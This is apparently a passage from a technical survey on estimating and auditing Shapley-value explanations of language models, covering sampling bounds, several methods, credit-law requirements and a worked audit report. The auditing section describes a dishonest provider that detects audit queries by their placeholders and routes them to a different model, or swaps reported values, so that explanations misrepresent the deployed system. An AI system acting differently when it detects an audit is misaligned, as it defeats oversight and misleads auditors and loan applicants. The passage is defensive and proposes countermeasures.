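Other work attributes a prediction to words or phrases without a sampling bound. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) explains FinBERT, a language model that scores the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. One example compares a report of strong quarterly earnings with a neutral sentence. The word "strong" has a Shapley value of 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. With three phrases, eight model calls give the exact values, so no sampling bound is necessary.

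Chen and Guo also prove that a phrase gets a value of at least zero if swapping it in for its baseline never lowers the output, regardless of the other phrases. Estimates from sampled orderings preserve this property because every recorded change is at least zero. Unbiased KernelSHAP estimates can be negative because their individual recorded values can have either sign.

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for most real prompts. Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. The text has nearly 50 words and therefore more than 10^14 coalitions. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found an interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". The SPEX explanation is appealing because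 the four words recall the original puzzle, but this does not show that either method's attributions are accurate.

| Work | Players | Calls per explanation | Measure of error | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEX, Kang and colleagues | Up to about 1,000 words or sentences | About 38,000 for 1,000 players | R² on 10,000 random masks | Infeasible for long texts |
| ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues | 256–512 words or 64–128 sentences | 4,096–36,864 for words, 768–7,168 for sentences | R² on 1,000 random masks | Infeasible |
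| Context pruning, Chen and colleagues | About 10 sentences | About 450 calls to a small network | Hoeffding bound plus 2η; human labels | Feasible with 1,024 calls |
| Reasoning models, Li and colleagues | Training examples and reasoning steps | One trained or approximated model per coalition | Hoeffding bound; success rate over at most 8 trials | Infeasible for large training sets |
| SkillShapley, Liu and colleagues | Steps of an agent's instructions | A fixed budget of agent evaluations | Comparison with exact values | Available for short instructions |
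| Financial text, Chen and Guo | 3 phrases in the example | 8 | Agreement with financial knowledge | Available |

### What small tests imply for large models

Most of the accuracy figures in earlier sections come from models with few features or from decision trees, because researchers can compute exact values for them. The only language model in the benchmark of Fumagalli and colleagues is DistilBERT with 14 players. The benchmark used 1,440 calls, or about 100 per player, which covered almost 9% of the 16,384 coalitions. At the same rate per player, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would have about one coalition in 10^296 covered. An estimator that is accurate at 9% coverage may be much less accurate when almost no coalitions are evaluated.

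Tests on tree models also favour tree surrogates. On DistilBERT, by contrast, uncorrected boosted trees had nearly five times the squared error of Leverage SHAP and about 12 times that of the same trees with a correction. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that an uncorrected surrogate can stay biased no matter how many calls it uses, because it may be unable to represent v.

Low error on small tests is a good reason to try an estimator, but it does not provide an ε for a large model. The worst-case bounds still apply because they do not depend on the model's size. A user can also test an estimator on the large model itself by splitting one prompt into ten passages, computing the exact values with 1,024 calls, and comparing them with the estimates. This catches programming errors and gives an idea of the typical error for passages, though not for tokens. For tokens, the earlier check with two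 independent unbiased estimates can measure the overall error of a SPEX-style explanation without exact values.

### Auditing with query access

An auditor who can query the model can estimate its Shapley values without the provider's help. The auditor fixes the value function v, draws the coalitions in private, and obtains estimates that are all within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. These estimates can also expose a wrong explanation. Suppose the provider reports 0.21 for a passage and the auditor's estimate is 0.12 with ε = 0.05. The true value then lies between 0.07 and 0.17, so the provider's number is off by at least 0.04. If the provider used a different v, the two numbers need not agree, so both parties have to name their value function first.

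An auditor can use a random sample of explanations to support a claim about all of them. The auditor flags an explanation if any of its values differs from the audit estimate by more than 0.05. An explanation with an error above 0.10 then has at most a 5% chance of going unflagged. If none of 62 randomly chosen explanations is flagged, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the provider's explanations contain an error above 0.10. If each explanation covers 20 passages, the audit takes about 627,000 calls.

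A limit on calls weakens these claims. If the provider allows 1,000 calls per explanation, the bound for unbiased KernelSHAP is ±0.17 for 20 passages and ±0.34 for 1,000 tokens. It is better to merge the 20 passages into nine groups and compute exact values, which takes 512 calls. The provider may also update the model during the audit, and the estimates would then describe a mixture of two models. The auditor should insist on a fixed version and repeat some early queries at the end to check for changes.

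A dishonest provider is a more serious problem, because it can easily recognise audit queries. Ordinary users rarely send text with half the passages replaced by placeholders. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants only if they live in a certain district, but the provider sends every prompt containing a placeholder to another model that looks only at income. For an applicant with the right district and a high income, both models approve the complete application and reject the empty one. The audit then gives income a value of 1 and the district 0, when the truth is the reverse, and making more calls would not correct the error.

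The auditor can make the queries harder to spot by filling the gaps with passages from real applications, although the mixed applications may still look odd. This also changes the value function v from the baseline to the marginal method, so the auditor must report that choice. Sending the queries through ordinary customer accounts helps too. Running the model on hardware the provider does not control is more reliable, provided the auditor has evidence that customers are served the same version.

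### Auditing explanations without the model

Auditing is much harder if the provider supplies only its decisions and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies this situation for explanations that consist of a region around an input and a simple rule that should imitate the model there. The auditor sees randomly drawn inputs with their decisions and explanations, and tries to estimate how often an explanation's rule is too inaccurate within its region.

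To check a rule, the auditor needs other inputs from the same region. Let λ be the probability that a random input falls into the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of inputs needed in the worst case grows roughly as 1/λ. With fewer inputs, any auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some model and explainer. They also gave an auditing method that needs inputs at about this rate of growth, so the size of the regions largely determines how hard the audit is.

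The regions can be tiny. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to the other class. For any ball around an input on the outer sphere, either a linear rule errs on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all data. In 20 dimensions, an auditor would need more than a billion inputs on average to find one other input in a ball where the rule errs on less than a sixth of the data.

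Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that Shapley explanations do not fit their definition, because these come with neither a region nor a rule. Their theorem therefore does not apply to SHAP, but there is a simple argument for Shapley values. An auditor who knows only v(all), v(none) and the reported values can check whether the values have the right sum. Any list of numbers with that sum is the exact explanation of some v, namely the additive function

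v(S) = v(none) + the sum of the reported values in S

In the loan example, a provider could swap the Shapley values of income and debt and report −0.02 for income, 0.26 for savings and 0.30 for debt. The total would still be 0.54 and the additive function would stay between 0 and 1, so an auditor could not detect the swap from the report alone.

Pooling many customers' explanations helps only if some customers' data match the mixed inputs that define v for other customers, which is rare when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot audit such explanations on their own and that a third party needs more access to the model. For Shapley values, querying masked inputs is enough for an additive guarantee if the provider answers honestly.

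### What the law asks for

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

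Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for the high-risk systems it covers to as late as December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III, so postponing them does not by itself change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, but it may leave unclear which systems count as high-risk in the meantime. Anyone who relies on the article should check the amended text.

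In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that states its reasons for refusing credit to give the specific, principal ones. The official commentary says that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and that lenders may use various methods to select them. For credit scores, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires disclosure of the key factors that lowered the score, normally no more than four, in order of importance.

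None of these rules sets a numerical error standard (an ε or δ) for explanations, prescribes a value function, or even requires Shapley values. Their requirements concern signs and ranks more than sizes, since a principal reason for a refusal must have counted against the applicant, and a list in order of importance is a ranking. No efficient method can guarantee correct signs and ranks for every model, so a lender has to show that the margins are large enough in the case at hand.

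In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau noted that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. It did not specify how accurate the approximation must be. The bureau withdrew many of its guidance documents in 2025, so the regulation is a safer basis for a compliance argument than the circular.

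### A worked audit statement

Because the law does not specify a standard, an audit report should state its own. Suppose a language model has refused a 20-passage loan application. The auditor has query access and uses unbiased KernelSHAP with ½ subtracted from every output. The model gives "approve" a probability of 0.22 for the full application and 0.50 when placeholders replace all the passages, so the Shapley values sum to −0.28. The figures in this example are invented, except for the number of calls, which is what the bound requires.

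| Passage | Estimate | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −0.24 | −0.29 to −0.19 |
| Employment history | −0.11 | −0.16 to −0.06 |
| Savings | +0.09 | +0.04 to +0.14 |
| Covering letter | −0.03 | −0.08 to +0.02 |
| Each of the 16 others | −0.04 to +0.04 | Includes zero |

The statement could read as follows:

> We explain one decision by one fixed version of the model, using the application's 20 passages as the players. A coalition's value is the probability that the model's next word is "approve" when a fixed neutral placeholder replaces each passage outside the coalition. We made 10,122 model calls: one with all passages, one with none, and 10,120 with coalitions that we drew at random and did not disclose in advance. With probability at least 95% over these draws (δ = 0.05), all 20 estimates are simultaneously within ε = 0.05 of the exact Shapley values. This assumes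 that the same model answered our queries and decided the application. The guarantee does not cover other placeholders, other ways of dividing the text, or other applications.

The next table gives one sentence on each subject that this evidence supports and one that it does not.

| Subject | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Size | "The missed payments have a Shapley value between −0.29 and −0.19." | "The missed payments counted about twice as much as the employment history." |
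| Sign | "The missed payments and the employment history both counted against the applicant." | "The covering letter counted against the applicant." |
| Rank | "The missed payments counted against the applicant more than any other passage." | "The employment history was the second most important reason for the refusal." |

The claim about "twice as much" is unsupported because the ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.8. The employment history cannot be ranked second because its estimate is only 0.08 below the covering letter's, and two estimates must differ by more than 0.10 to settle their order. If the true difference is also 0.08, a fresh sample of about 9,200 further calls for just these two passages would settle which counted more. Ranking the employment history second would also require ruling out the other 16 passages, some of which have estimates as low as −0.04.
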